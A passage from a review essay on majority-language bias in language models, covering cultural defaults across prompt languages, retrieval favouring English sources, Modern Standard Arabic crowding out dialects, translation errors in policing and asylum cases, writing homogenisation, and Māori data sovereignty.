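| Long-term orientation | English | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Long-term orientation | Chinese | 0.64 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | English | −0.34 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.61 |
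| Indulgence | Chinese | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

The evidence that a model's values follow its developer's country is weak. The two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama, did not both score higher or both score lower than the two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, on any of the six dimensions in either language. For long-term orientation in English, GPT-4.1 had the same score as Qwen, and Llama had the same score as DeepSeek.

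The finding about language is somewhat stronger. Few scores changed significantly between English and Chinese, and most of those that did belonged to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. But some dimensions had few statements (24 for long-term orientation), so the test could have missed moderate effects. Also, no Chinese speaker had checked the machine translations.

The two studies measure different things, so they don't conflict here. A question about unemployment insurance is incomplete without a country, and the language is a clue to which one. A model can agree or disagree with "Unpaid internships should be banned" without choosing a country, so it can switch from American to Chinese labour law when the language changes and still express the same opinion about internships. Their findings do conflict on the influence of the developer's country, which did not determine the default in the audit. When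 they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese models assumed American rules even more often than the American models did.

Other studies of values also found no simple rule. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested the developer's country and the prompt language separately, and neither reliably produced the expected cultural pattern. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), prompts in the user's own language made Claude's advice less individualistic than English prompts that named the same country, but made Gemini's more individualistic. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) found that most of the eight models they tested were closest to American values when the prompt named no culture. The models also had trouble matching Chinese values on request, although two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

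### Which sources the answers rely on

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which could correct a wrong assumption if the search found local sources. A retrieval program ranks documents by how closely they match the question, and the language model then writes an answer from the top few. Either step can favour one language over others.

In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) tested the steps separately with 170 documents about an invented festival and an invented war. The models couldn't have learned about either in training, so they had to rely on the documents, which were in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic and partly conflicted. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question, whereas an even mix would have given 20%.

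In the second step, each model received two documents in different languages. When one was in the language of the question, 42% of the answers came mainly from that document, 30% came mainly from the other, and only 9% combined the two. When neither was in that language, the models used English documents most often (49%) and Hindi (41%) and Arabic (40%) documents least often.

So the main preference was for the user's own language, followed by English and other large languages when that wasn't available. But several retrieval programs ranked Arabic documents highest when none were in the language of the question, which is hard to explain by the amount of training data. The language models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations old.

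Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, kept the content of the documents fixed and changed only the language. They gave models an English question, several documents and a statement that exactly one document supported. The model had to supply the number of that document as a citation. The other documents stayed in English. The table shows how often four of the six models cited the right document, depending on its language:

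| Model | English | French | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 46.3% | 27.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 65.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 75.4% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 68.8% | 67.3% |

Ki and colleagues interpret this as a preference for English, but a model that reads Swahili badly would produce the same pattern. The largest drops were in Swahili and Bengali, where poor reading is most likely. Poor reading could also explain another of their experiments, in which models often cited an irrelevant English document instead of a relevant one in another language. The models may have preferred English or failed to recognise that the other document was relevant.

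Their test with questions in other languages gives better evidence of a preference. If poor reading of non-English documents were the only problem, models should have cited English documents most accurately whatever the language of the question. Instead, in 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the right document was in the language of the question and the rest were in English. As in the study by Sharma and colleagues, it mattered whether a document was in the language of the question, as well as whether it was in English.

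Commercial chatbots search the real web, where far more pages are in English. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that English Wikipedia was the chatbots' most cited source, and that nine of the ten most cited sources were mainly in English, although most of the news regions studied were not English-speaking. In answers to Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, while RBC, the most cited Russian outlet, received 2.2%. These counts can't distinguish a preference for English from a shortage of accessible local pages.

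AI search products can cite sources that are in the user's language but come from another country. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), researchers asked these products about mental health in seven languages. Spanish questions often led to the Spanish pages of American government sites. For Japanese and Spanish, 38% of citations went to websites with a national domain, such as *.jp*, compared with 3.3% for Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. Counting Twi pages on other domains raised the share of suitable sources for Twi from 2.5% to 37.6%. Twi speakers could therefore often read the source, but it seldom came from a Ghanaian website. ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, and a third of the Twi answers had none.

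A foreign source can also override what a model has learned about local customs. Arif and colleagues named a country in the prompt and added a false statement about its customs, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately. The share of advice that fitted the real local norm fell from 58–75% to 16–43%. When the researchers blocked two of the models from using the false statement during computation, the share returned almost to its normal level, so those models still contained the correct information. The researchers put the false statements directly in the prompt, but a page retrieved by search reaches the model in much the same way. A model that has learned Indonesian customs could therefore still give American advice after retrieving an American etiquette guide.

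## When the dominant language is not English

Nearly all the evidence for majority-language bias so far concerns English. The bias may be specific to English, or any language with a large enough share of the training data may cause it. One way to test this is to study Chinese models, because their developers have good reasons to favour Mandarin. Another is to study small languages related to a larger one, because a model might drift toward the larger language instead of English.

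### What Chinese developers prioritise

Wen-Yi, Jo and Mimno (2025), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, compared six Chinese models with four Western ones on 21 languages and varieties. People in China speak hundreds of languages besides Mandarin, and governments there have at times supported these languages and at times promoted Mandarin alone. The researchers considered four hypotheses:

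| Hypothesis | What Chinese models should do better than Western ones |
|---|---|
| Null | Nothing |
| Mandarin | Mandarin only |
| Pluralist | Mandarin and China's other languages |
| Regional | Mandarin and the larger languages of East and Southeast Asia |

All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The Chinese ones included Qwen2.5 and Yi-1.5, and the Western ones were Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. The first of three tests measured how well a model predicts the same sentences in different languages:

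information parity = total surprise at the English text / total surprise at its translation

Surprise is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens. If a model's surprise is 100 on an English passage and 250 on the Tibetan version, its parity for Tibetan is 0.4. The second test used multiple-choice questions about short passages. In the third, models had to name the language of 101 texts in each of four minority languages.

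| Language | Information parity | Reading questions | Naming the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Chinese models better | Chinese models better | Not tested |
| Cantonese | Chinese models better | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tibetan | Both groups poor | Most models near chance | Most models named at least 75% |
| Mongolian | Not tested | Not tested | Most models named at least 75% |
| Uyghur | Not tested | Not tested | Most models failed, Llama 3 did well |
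| Kazakh | Not tested | Not tested | All models poor |
| French, German, Italian, Spanish | Western models better | Groups similar | Not tested |

The table covers the instruction-tuned models. The results fit the Mandarin hypothesis best. Chinese models were as bad at Tibetan as Western ones, which counts against the pluralist hypothesis, and the best model at recognising Uyghur was American. The Chinese models also had no clear advantage on reading questions in neighbouring countries' languages, such as Japanese or Thai. Before instruction tuning, they did better on reading questions in most languages, but these included European ones, so this doesn't suggest that their developers prioritised regional languages.

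The two groups' average scores correlated across languages at 0.93 for information parity and 0.99 for reading. Wen-Yi and colleagues suggest that both groups train on similar mixes of languages. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5's developers tested it in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, but not in China's minority languages.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the scores range from near chance in Tibetan to very good in French. Across a range that wide, the scores of almost any two groups of competent models would correlate strongly, even if one group had a modest regional preference. The Cantonese advantage doesn't fit the Mandarin hypothesis neatly, but Cantonese shares most of its characters with Mandarin, so the advantage may come from Mandarin text rather than from any effort to support Cantonese.

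The study measures skill, so it can't show whether a Chinese model's Tibetan has Mandarin patterns. But it suggests that these developers have added a second majority language alongside the first. Chinese and English web pages made up 86% of the text used to train InternLM2, an earlier version of one of the models.

### Modern Standard Arabic and the spoken varieties

The clearest evidence of bias toward a language other than English comes from Arabic. Arabic speakers grow up with a regional variety and learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) later, mostly at school. MSA dominates news and formal writing, and therefore the training data. Regional varieties can differ so much that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian, according to work cited in *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim et al., 2024).

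They tested nine models on the varieties of eight countries. Some prompts were in the variety itself, while others asked for it in English. Two classifiers scored each reply:

score = how dialectal the text is (0 to 1) × probability that it comes from the right country

A reply rated 0.9 for dialect and 0.6 for Egypt would score 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) as Egyptian Arabic. When the prompt was in dialect, almost all average scores were below 0.5. When the request was in English, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half the varieties.

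Most of the failed replies were in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). The dialect rating correlated with the final score at 0.91 to 0.99, which Robinson and colleagues interpret as a sign that models seldom chose the wrong dialect. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the final score is the dialect rating multiplied by a second number. But when the researchers read the replies, they also found that the models wrote pure MSA by default.

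The models seem able to write dialectal Arabic but tend not to. Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic judged the instruction-tuned models' replies fluent and useful, but mostly in the wrong variety. More dialectal replies were not noticeably less fluent. Five examples in the prompt improved Command R+, and its version without instruction tuning kept to the dialect better, though partly by repeating the prompt. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian Arabic.

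The problem persists. *AMIYA Shared Task* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the baseline in a 2026 competition to build better models of Arabic dialects scored between 0.9% for Saudi Arabic and 11.1% for Egyptian on the same measure. However, automatic scores can exaggerate the problem. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a different language-identification program gave models an accuracy of zero for Gulf Arabic, even where the text was clearly colloquial and plausible for the region.

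One variety can also dominate within a dialect. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) first compares sentences in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) with sentences from three Egyptian cities. Four of five models most often gave MSA the highest probability, and the fifth had extra training on Egyptian Arabic. The paper then takes sentences in Sa'idi, the less prestigious Arabic of southern Egypt, and in most cases changes a single feature to its Cairo equivalent. Four models gave the Cairo version the highest probability about 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so about half the time.

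A third version of each sentence had a meaningless form in the same place. When the models ranked the Cairo version first, they ranked the Sa'idi version above the meaningless one in about 90% of cases. They had therefore learned the Sa'idi forms but still favoured Cairo's, even in a sentence that was otherwise Sa'idi. This test is better than most at distinguishing bias against a form from failure to learn it. But it used only 134 sets of sentences, and the comparison of cities complicates the result, because models chose sentences from Aswan, in the south, more often than those from Cairo. Whole sentences differ in many ways, so this preference may have little to do with Sa'idi features.

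In both studies, the errors point to a more dominant form of Arabic rather than to English. Neither study tested whether the models' Modern Standard Arabic itself contains English patterns.

### Javanese, Nynorsk and Galician

There is much less evidence for other regional standards. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, but Indonesian is the language of government and schooling. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that ChatGPT, when translating Javanese and Sundanese, occasionally produced a related language instead of the requested one. That language was most likely Indonesian, but it could have been Malay.

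*Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) counted loanwords among the 100 words each model used most often in stories. Loanwords made up 16% of these words in Mixtral's Sundanese stories and 13% in its Javanese stories, while GPT-4o and Claude had none. The count doesn't separate Indonesian loanwords from English ones, so it can't show which language influenced the output. The Minangkabau dialogues that native speakers had to rewrite for MIDI can't show this either.

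About 10–15% of Norwegians use Nynorsk, according to *NorEval*, and far more use Bokmål. Yet in *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024), models mostly did better on Nynorsk quiz questions than on Bokmål ones. With the prompt that suited it best, the best model answered 71.9% of the Nynorsk questions correctly and 63.7% of the Bokmål ones. These results give no sign that the dominance of Bokmål made Nynorsk harder for models to understand, though the two sets of questions may not be equally hard. A reading test also can't show whether Bokmål forms slip into a model's written Nynorsk.

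Dominant languages could influence smaller ones through mislabelled training data. *FastSpell* (2024), which presents a language-identification program, reports that an earlier program often confused closely related languages in web text, especially when one had far more resources, as with Bokmål and Nynorsk or Spanish and Galician. If a collection labelled Nynorsk contains Bokmål pages, a model will learn Bokmål words as Nynorsk. Human-made datasets have similar faults. The organisers of the Arabic competition found that many sentences labelled as dialect in one dataset were actually Modern Standard Arabic.

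Galician, a language of northwestern Spain, is a useful case because its closest large relative is Portuguese, while the dominant language around it is Spanish. *Der Effizienz- und Intelligenzbegriff in der Lexikographie und kuenstlichen Intelligenz* (2024) describes a small experiment in which ChatGPT wrote dictionary articles in Galician, but parts of them came out in another language, mostly Portuguese and sometimes Spanish. Linguistic closeness seems to have mattered more than national dominance or the amount of training text, although a pilot with one chatbot can't establish a general pattern.

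Although Portuguese is a large language, a model can still replace it with a larger neighbour, Spanish. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) lists 20 cases in which the model Gemma transcribed Portuguese speech as Spanish. For *O vinho de agosto não faz suco* ("August wine doesn't make juice"), it wrote *El vino de agosto no hace suco*, which is Spanish except for *suco*, the Portuguese word for juice. These are selected failures in speech recognition, so they don't show how common the problem is.

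### Why a close relative both helps and misleads

The words already in the text normally keep a model writing in one language. This works less well when two languages are related, because many of those words exist in both.

If a model has seen 100 times as much text in a standard language as in a dialect, the odds before it reads anything are 100 to 1 that a text is in the standard. A word that both varieties use equally often doesn't change the odds. A word that is 20 times as common in the dialect reduces them to 5 to 1, and a second such word makes the dialect more likely, at 4 to 1. In an unrelated language, almost every word would be thousands of times as common as it is in the standard, so a single word would be enough to identify the language.

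Real models don't calculate odds in this way, but the example shows how the same shared words can cause both effects. They let the model apply what it has learned from the standard to the dialect, but they also make it harder for the model to distinguish which of the two it is writing. The example only partly explains the Arabic results. It implies that a prompt written entirely in dialect should produce a reply in dialect, yet the dialectness of the prompt was only weakly related to that of the reply (a correlation of 0.31). Instruction tuning on formal answers probably accounts for some of the remaining preference for MSA.

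Dialects do benefit from being close to the dominant language. *From FusHa to Folk* (Khalak, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) tested older models that analyse text but don't write it. A model trained only on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) was competitive with dialect models at labelling parts of speech and names in several dialects. It was weaker at recognising whether a text was positive or negative, which depends more on local idioms and forms of negation.

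The same study also found drawbacks to combining dialects. A model trained on 5.8 billion tokens from many dialects often did worse on Egyptian than one trained on 1.07 billion tokens of Egyptian alone. A model trained on only 20 million tokens of Algerian often beat it on Algerian. The broader models did better on Lebanese and Jordanian, whose own models had under 4 million tokens each. Combining dialects therefore seems to help most where there is almost no text, though the models also differed in other ways, such as their vocabularies.

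Related words can also mislead a model about meaning. For example, Arabic *laḥm* means "meat", while Hebrew *leḥem* means "bread". *When Similar Means Different* (2026) gave models pairs of Arabic and Hebrew words and asked which sentences the words fitted. When two words looked alike but differed in meaning, and the text had no vowel marks, most of Gemma 4's errors were cases where it accepted the word in both the Arabic and the Hebrew sentences.

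### Separating transfer from confusion

Translation scores often mix the two effects. *Alexandria* (2026) tested 24 models on Arabic from 13 countries and found that sentences sharing more words with Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) tended to score better. The table gives the share of words in common with MSA and the scores of one model, Command A, for translation from English, measured with a version of BLEU.

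| Country | Overlap with MSA | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 0.23 | 29.4 |
| Yemen | 0.19 | 20.5 |
| Egypt | 0.17 | 29.5 |
| Morocco | 0.10 | 20.0 |

*Alexandria* treats the link as a sign that closeness to MSA makes translation easier. But the score counts matching words, so a model that wrote MSA would also match a Saudi reference better than a Moroccan one. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore be confusion. Native speakers' ratings support this, because average scores for meaning stayed above 3 out of 5 while those for dialect and fluency fell to about 2 for some models and countries. Egypt and Yemen also show that overlap isn't the only factor. Egyptian Arabic has far more text online than most other dialects.

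Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, tried to reduce the confusion directly. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to rewrite sentences between MSA and 25 city dialects. During training they estimated which directions in the model's hidden states distinguish MSA from the dialects, and penalised the model for using them:

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.01 × size of the MSA component

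This raised the dialects' chrF++ scores by an average of 2.0 points over ordinary training, and the Cairo dialect's score by 4.9 points. The dialects already furthest from MSA inside the model, such as those of Tunis and Beirut, gained least. The model's MSA got worse.

Elshabrawy and colleagues also found that, across several models, dialect output tended to be better when the hidden states for a dialect and for MSA pointed in similar directions in the early and middle layers. They conclude that the two need to be close enough to share knowledge but far enough apart to keep the dialect's own features. The intervention is the best evidence for this trade-off, but they tested it on one small model and scored dialect output only on MSA input sentences. The penalty may have worked partly by stopping the model from copying its input, which would help less when a user asks a question in dialect.

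A model can prefer MSA without using it as an internal step in processing dialects. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) compared the hidden states for MSA and 25 dialects in five models. The varieties overlapped heavily, but the dialects were not drawn toward MSA more than toward one another, so the preference may arise when the model selects output words. Similarly, *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) found signs that models translate between mutually intelligible languages without going through English.

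*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested whether the languages that help each other most are also the ones that models mix up most. Models received examples in one language and a task in another. Wrong-language output correlated moderately with transfer on some tasks, but the pattern varied by task and model. The study therefore treats transfer and confusion as distinct problems. It measured only replies in the wrong language, so it would have missed a Galician sentence with a few Portuguese words in it.

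Researchers could separate the effects more directly by training similar models on the same small amount of Galician, each with an equal amount of Portuguese, Spanish or English added. They could then measure how well each model predicts native Galician and how often the Galician it generates borrows from the added language. The transfer scores of Longpre and colleagues cover only prediction.

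## Effects on speakers and on the languages

A model's bias or lack of skill harms people only when someone relies on its output, so a low benchmark score alone is not evidence of harm. The clearest documented harms are in policing and asylum, where courts or lawyers later examined a bad translation. Most of these cases involve older translation programs, and many of the errors show no influence from a dominant language. The main worry for the languages themselves is that people will gradually start writing the way models do. An experiment supports part of that argument, but only for writing in English.

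### Police searches and asylum claims

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook photo of himself next to a bulldozer. He had captioned it "good morning" in Arabic, but Facebook's translation program translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, a blog post by a professional interpreter, reports that no Arabic-speaking officer checked the original before the arrest (rpstranslations, 2026). Police questioned the man for several hours before releasing him.

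The post also describes two American cases in which courts excluded evidence from searches because police had used Google Translate to ask for permission. In Kansas in 2017, the program translated "Can I search the car?" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" In Pennsylvania in 2018, it translated part of a driver's Spanish answer as "a bear for the girl".

The Kansas error follows an English pattern. English uses the same verb in *search for a car* and *search a car*, while Spanish uses *buscar* for looking for something and usually *registrar* for a police search. The Pennsylvania answer is just garbled, so although neither driver gave valid consent, only the Kansas error looks like majority-language bias.

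Mistranslations can also damage asylum claims, because officials may treat a changed detail as an inconsistency. A report in the AI Incident Database describes an Afghan woman's statement in which a translation program had replaced "I" with "we". The Lowy Institute describes what appears to be the same case and says the authorities denied her claim. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes another woman, who had reported abuse by *mi jefe*, colloquial Spanish for "my father". A translation program rendered it as "my boss", and the authorities initially denied her asylum.

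Both accounts come from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators who work with migrants. The network sees many such cases, but it has an interest in promoting human translation. Context reported that one of the network's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. That figure can't be applied to asylum claims in general, because people may be more likely to seek the network's help when something has gone wrong. The programs were also translating into English, so these were errors in interpreting the original and don't show whether the programs write Pashto or Spanish in an English way.

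Governments are still adopting translation tools. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports many errors in the first six months of GCTranslate, the Canadian federal government's AI translator. The number of errors doesn't measure how many people relied on a wrong translation.

### Advice on health and legal status

There is some evidence from real chatbot users. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026), 9,035 people across Nepal asked a chatbot questions in Nepali. About a fifth were community health volunteers. Health experts judged the answers to some 14,000 questions and rated only 35.1% as "proper", meaning accurate, complete and free of major problems with safety or usefulness.

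The remaining answers were not all wrong or dangerous, because an answer could also fail for being too long or for mentioning a contraceptive that people can't buy in Nepal. The contraceptive example resembles a norm default, but the overall figure combines it with many other faults. The study had no English comparison and did not track what people did with the advice. It took place in 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. The model's accuracy stayed about the same when it was given 22 health booklets, leaflets and training manuals to draw on, most of them from Nepal's health ministry.

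Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* compares chatbot answers in English with answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. In 2025, eight linguists made 655 evaluations of answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small to questions that refugees might ask. The non-English answers were less accurate and less useful, with the largest gaps in Pashto and Sorani. One question described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss in a person who could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. Every non-English answer listed herbal remedies, but in English, Gemini sometimes refused to give such a list and advised the person to get medical care.

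One Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. Respond Crisis Translation attributes such advice to an assumption that government offices are safe to approach. That assumption isn't tied to a particular language, so an English-speaking refugee might get the same advice. The linguists were testing the models, so nobody acted on these answers. Nobody acted on the answers in Wang and Suresh's audit of which country's rules chatbots assume, either.

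Speakers of smaller languages also get less useful answers, and often pay more for them because their text takes more tokens. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests from 2024 in which GPT-4 followed instructions about 80% of the time in low-resource languages and almost always in English. Models also tend to refuse harmful requests less reliably in smaller languages, because developers concentrate their safety work on English.

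### How suggestions could change the way people write

Email programs, word processors and browsers now suggest words as people type. The argument that this will make languages and styles more alike has five steps:

1. People accept wording that a model suggests.
2. The suggestions lean toward the forms and norms of a dominant society.
3. What people write with the model therefore moves toward those forms and norms.
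4. People keep the new habits when they write without the model, and others learn from them.
5. Developers train later models on the resulting text, which makes the suggestions lean further.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested the first three steps. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random group of 36 Indians and 29 Americans received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

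Participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions, but accepted wording made up 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one. The suggestions favored Western culture. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. For Indian participants, the first celebrity suggested was almost always Western and never the person they ended up writing about. The model could make Indian suggestions, but only after the writer had typed something that pointed to India.

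To test the third step, Agarwal and colleagues turned the texts into vectors representing their meaning and measured how similar the vectors were. They also trained a program to tell Indian texts from American ones.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts (maximum 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Texts the program attributed to the right country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
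| Leave requests the program attributed to the right country | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The leave requests are the most informative, because they contain few obvious clues such as *Diwali* or *pizza*. Of the participants who had suggestions, 55% were Indian, so a program that always answered "India" would have been right 55% of the time. The trained program did only slightly better, at 60%.

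Greater similarity could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans, that Americans wrote more like Indians, or that both wrote more like the model. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Suggestions brought Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, and American texts 0.12 standard deviations closer to unassisted Indian writing.

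That difference fits a Western lean, but it is small and has other possible explanations. The Indian participants used more of the model's wording, so their texts could change more. Agarwal and colleagues regard this heavier use as a real cultural difference, not a flaw in the experiment, but it makes the effect of the lean harder to isolate. The suggestions also made texts more alike *within* each country, so some of the convergence may be toward a general machine style. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people as independent, and so make the results look more certain than they are.

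Evidence that people changed their preferences is weaker. Sushi was the favourite food in three Indian texts written with suggestions and in none written without them. Christmas was the favourite festival in 5 of 36 assisted texts and 3 of 24 unassisted ones, nearly the same share. Indian public figures appeared in 44% of the assisted texts and 54% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The paper's examples suggest a change in detail instead. One Indian writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while an assisted text described family gatherings, happiness and warmth.

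With the suggestions, Indians finished 35% faster overall and Americans 30% faster, and the difference in time saved was not statistically significant. Indian writers who use such a tool may therefore save as much time as Americans while giving up more of their own style. The paper also concludes that the suggestions benefited Americans more, but this is true only of the time gained per accepted suggestion.

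Everyone in the experiment wrote in English, so it compared Indian and American styles within one language and doesn't show that suggestions make people's Hindi or Yoruba more like English. The effect in those languages could be smaller if fluent speakers reject poor suggestions, or larger if learners accept wording they can't judge. Participants also wrote in a single session, and none of those who had suggestions later wrote without them, so the fourth step remains untested. A suitable test would give speakers of a smaller language a suggestion tool for several months, then compare their unaided writing with that of non-users.

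The fifth step resembles what has already happened in some small Wikipedias, where machine-translated pages fill the site. Peppin and colleagues describe a related cycle, in which developers use strong models to write training text for the languages those models already handle well. Smaller languages benefit less, so the gap in model performance between languages grows even if nobody's style changes.

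Speakers can also lose variety within their own language. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) reports that ChatGPT writes fluent Māori, but in the standardised form that schools teach and national broadcasters use. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato told the Waikato Herald that tools need to handle different dialects, because a single common form loses much of the language's richness. Schools and broadcasters were spreading the standard form long before chatbots existed, so the additional effect of chatbots would be hard to measure.

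### Is flawed support better than none?

People who worry about the survival of small languages disagree about how AI will affect those languages. Reporting published by the Pulitzer Center describes large language models as accelerating language loss, much as colonisation did. Massey University's *AI speaks English* warns instead that languages without AI support will decline as more of life moves online. Both are predictions, and neither source measures how many people have stopped or started using a language because of AI.

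Supporters of imperfect tools can point to people who otherwise have little access to information. Nepalis face stigma and widespread myths when they look for information on sexual health, and a chatbot lets them ask anonymously. In *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), participants in Latin American workshops hoped chatbots could help patients in remote or poor areas and between appointments, and also feared false or dangerous advice. Those in Argentina found that the chatbot handled local slang well, but the researchers had given it Spanish instructions tailored to each group.

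Language technology can also help revive a language. Māori families use Te Hiku Media's online services to listen to interviews, watch ceremonies and learn pronunciation, according to National Indigenous Times' *Teaching the machines to speak*. Lee Palamo, who is behind the new AI tool Oriwa, told Te Ao Māori News (2025) that such a tool should supplement other ways of learning Māori rather than replace them.

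The case against flawed tools is strongest for learners, who may not notice when a model gets something wrong. IEEE Spectrum reports that 4.3% of New Zealanders speak Māori fluently, while about 30% can speak more than a few words or phrases, so roughly six in seven people with some Māori are not fluent. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, told Te Ao Māori News that some people fear AI could create new dialects that replace traditional words and meanings.

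Deaf New Zealanders have similar concerns about New Zealand Sign Language. In *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026), Catherine Greenwood, chair of the official board for the language, asks whether AI tools for learners use the right signs. She also sees a very high risk in health care and the courts. These are warnings, and it would take a study of learners to show whether wrong forms are spreading.

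Whether a flawed tool is better than none depends largely on what people would use instead and whether they can check the result. A Nepali speaker with no other source of health information may gain from a chatbot that is often incomplete, provided its errors aren't dangerous. The trooper in Pennsylvania, however, used Google Translate instead of the professionally translated Spanish consent forms he had in his car. A fluent Māori speaker can correct a model's draft, but a beginner may learn its mistakes and pass them on.

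### Who controls the data and builds the tools

Some communities object to how companies get their language data, even if the resulting tools work well. OpenAI trained its speech-recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that develops its own language technology, responded through its Papa Reo project with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The article's main questions about such models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), are where the developers got Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release it to everyone.

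Te Hiku trains its models only on material that people have contributed with full consent. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku's archive holds about 1,000 hours of Māori speech spanning more than 30 years, less than OpenAI collected from the web. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings. Te Hiku releases its tools under a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, which forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told National Indigenous Times that each community must keep control of its data. He argues that large companies fail Indigenous languages because they take data without helping communities develop their own skills.

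Māori experts don't all describe this control as ownership. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that the technologist Amber Craig regards information as a living treasure that people look after rather than own. She wants the data to stay in Māori hands so that its value doesn't leave the community. Taiuru has compared data to land and natural resources, but he has also said that no one person can own a language and that companies already have the Māori language. These positions are compatible if the claim concerns particular recordings and knowledge rather than the words of the language. For example, Taiuru asks for special care with genealogies and oral traditions, which a family or tribe may want to keep private even though anyone can learn Māori.

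The demands also differ in how much they would require of a large company. New Zealand's sign language board wants more Deaf people, including Deaf Māori, to take part in developing new technology, which a company could arrange while keeping control of its product. Jones's demand would require more, because a community that controls its data can refuse to let a company use it.

If Māori speakers keep their best recordings and texts out of general models, those models will have less native Māori to learn from and may rely more on translations. The models' Māori could then become worse or more like English, and many learners might still use it because ChatGPT is free and familiar. Te Hiku's approach avoids this problem only for people who choose its tools, and a smaller community may not have a broadcaster with decades of recordings to start from.

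## Remedies and how well they work

Te Hiku builds separate tools from recordings that Māori speakers have chosen to share. Most other remedies are meant to improve general models by changing their training data, how developers train them or how people use them. Any of these may change only the surface of the text, and those that deal with culture may replace an American default with a stereotype. Some also improve a model's skill in a language without making its writing less like English. The table lists the remedies in the order they act.

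| Remedy | What it changes | What it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native text | Training data | Lack of skill, English patterns | Collecting text with speakers' consent |
| Fairer tokenisers | How text becomes tokens | Lack of skill, high prices | New training for the model |
| Continued pretraining | Parameters | Lack of skill, some English patterns | Computing, native text |
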